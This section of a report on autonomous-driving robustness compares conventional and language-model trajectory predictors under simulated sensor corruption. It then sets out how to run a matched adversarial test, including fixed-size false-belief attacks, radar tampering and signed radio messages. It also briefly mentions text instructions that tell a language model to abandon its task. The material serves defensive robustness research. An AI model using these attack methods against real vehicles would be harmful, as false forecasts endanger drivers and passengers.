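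### The closest existing comparison

No published study up to December 2026 appears to have given a conventional predictor and a language-model predictor the same false information in the same scenes. The closest work is the benchmark by Liao and colleagues, which tests both kinds of driving model on the same nuScenes scenes with the same simulated darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur.

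The table covers the camera-only systems. Each pair of numbers gives the clean result, then the average over the six conditions.

| System | Type | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Conventional | 0.66 → 0.94 m | 0.13 → 0.65% |
| VAD | Conventional | 0.72 → 0.86 m | 0.22 → 0.52% |
| DriveVLM | Language model | 0.69 → 0.81 m | 0.29 → 0.45% |
| OpenEMMA | Language model | 0.95 → 1.09 m | 0.58 → 0.56% |
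| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | Language model | 0.43 → 0.56 m | 0.18 → 0.25% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-model systems withstand sensor corruption better than the conventional systems. The collision rates support this, though UniAD's collision rate on uncorrupted input corresponds to only about seven of 5,689 frames. The path errors don't clearly support it, since they rose by 19% and 42% for the conventional systems and by 15% to 31% for the language-model systems.

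OpenEMMA's error stayed between 1.08 and 1.10 m in all six conditions. It may look robust because it hardly uses its camera, and it also receives five seconds of the car's speed and curvature.

The benchmark cannot establish how semantic and sensor attacks differ, because no attacker chooses its weather effects and its text corruptions apply only to the language-model systems. The systems also differ in their inputs and training.

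### How to run a matched test

To test whether the type of predictor matters, a tester could train a conventional network and a language model on the same highway recordings. Both would receive the same length of history for the same vehicles, as numbers for the network and as text for the language model. The tester should train each model several times.

The two predictors should be about equally accurate before the attack. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests several types of trajectory model, none described as a language model. All had similarly low errors on clean data, so a difference under attack was unlikely to come from one model being worse at the task.

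A robustness test that swaps the predictor should keep the rest of the car's software fixed. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) did this with planners, although it is not a study of attacks. It replaced UniAD's learned planner with sixteen textbook planners and kept the same perception software and controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

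The attack's size should be the size of the false belief, since a count of changed pixels or letters means little across different inputs. For example, both predictors might receive a report that the car at the left rear is 9 km/h slower than it really is, for two seconds. The attacker should have the same knowledge and number of attempts against each, and no access to the vehicle's true future path. The tester can then calculate:

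extra vulnerability = rise in the language model's error − rise in the conventional model's error

Wang and Liu's attack raised their model's sideways error by 0.31 m. If, hypothetically, an equivalent attack raised a conventional model's error by 0.25 m, the language model's extra vulnerability would be only 0.06 m.

Some of that rise may be a sensible response to false information. In a simulator, the tester can make the slower speed true, rerun the scene, and see how the simulated driver behaves. If the forecast shifts much further than the driver's path does, it is an overreaction.

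The test needs many scenes. The attack might cause a wrong manoeuvre in 13% of scenes for one model and 9% for the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need about 960 scenes per model if each model had separate scenes. Using the same scenes for both would normally require fewer.

Comparing the two routes requires a different test, in which an attacker would try to give the same predictor the same false value by each route. The attacker would tamper with the radar in one set of runs and send a signed radio message in the other, with the car's normal tracking and message checks switched on. If both routes put identical digits in the prompt at the same moment, the forecast should be the same apart from random variation. The test should therefore measure how often the false value reaches the prompt by each route and how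 long it stays there.

The matched test can also include commands, because UniAD takes a navigation command too. The tester can swap left for right in both systems. Rewording and instructions to abandon the task have no numerical equivalent, so the tester should report their effects separately, as risks that come with using a language model.
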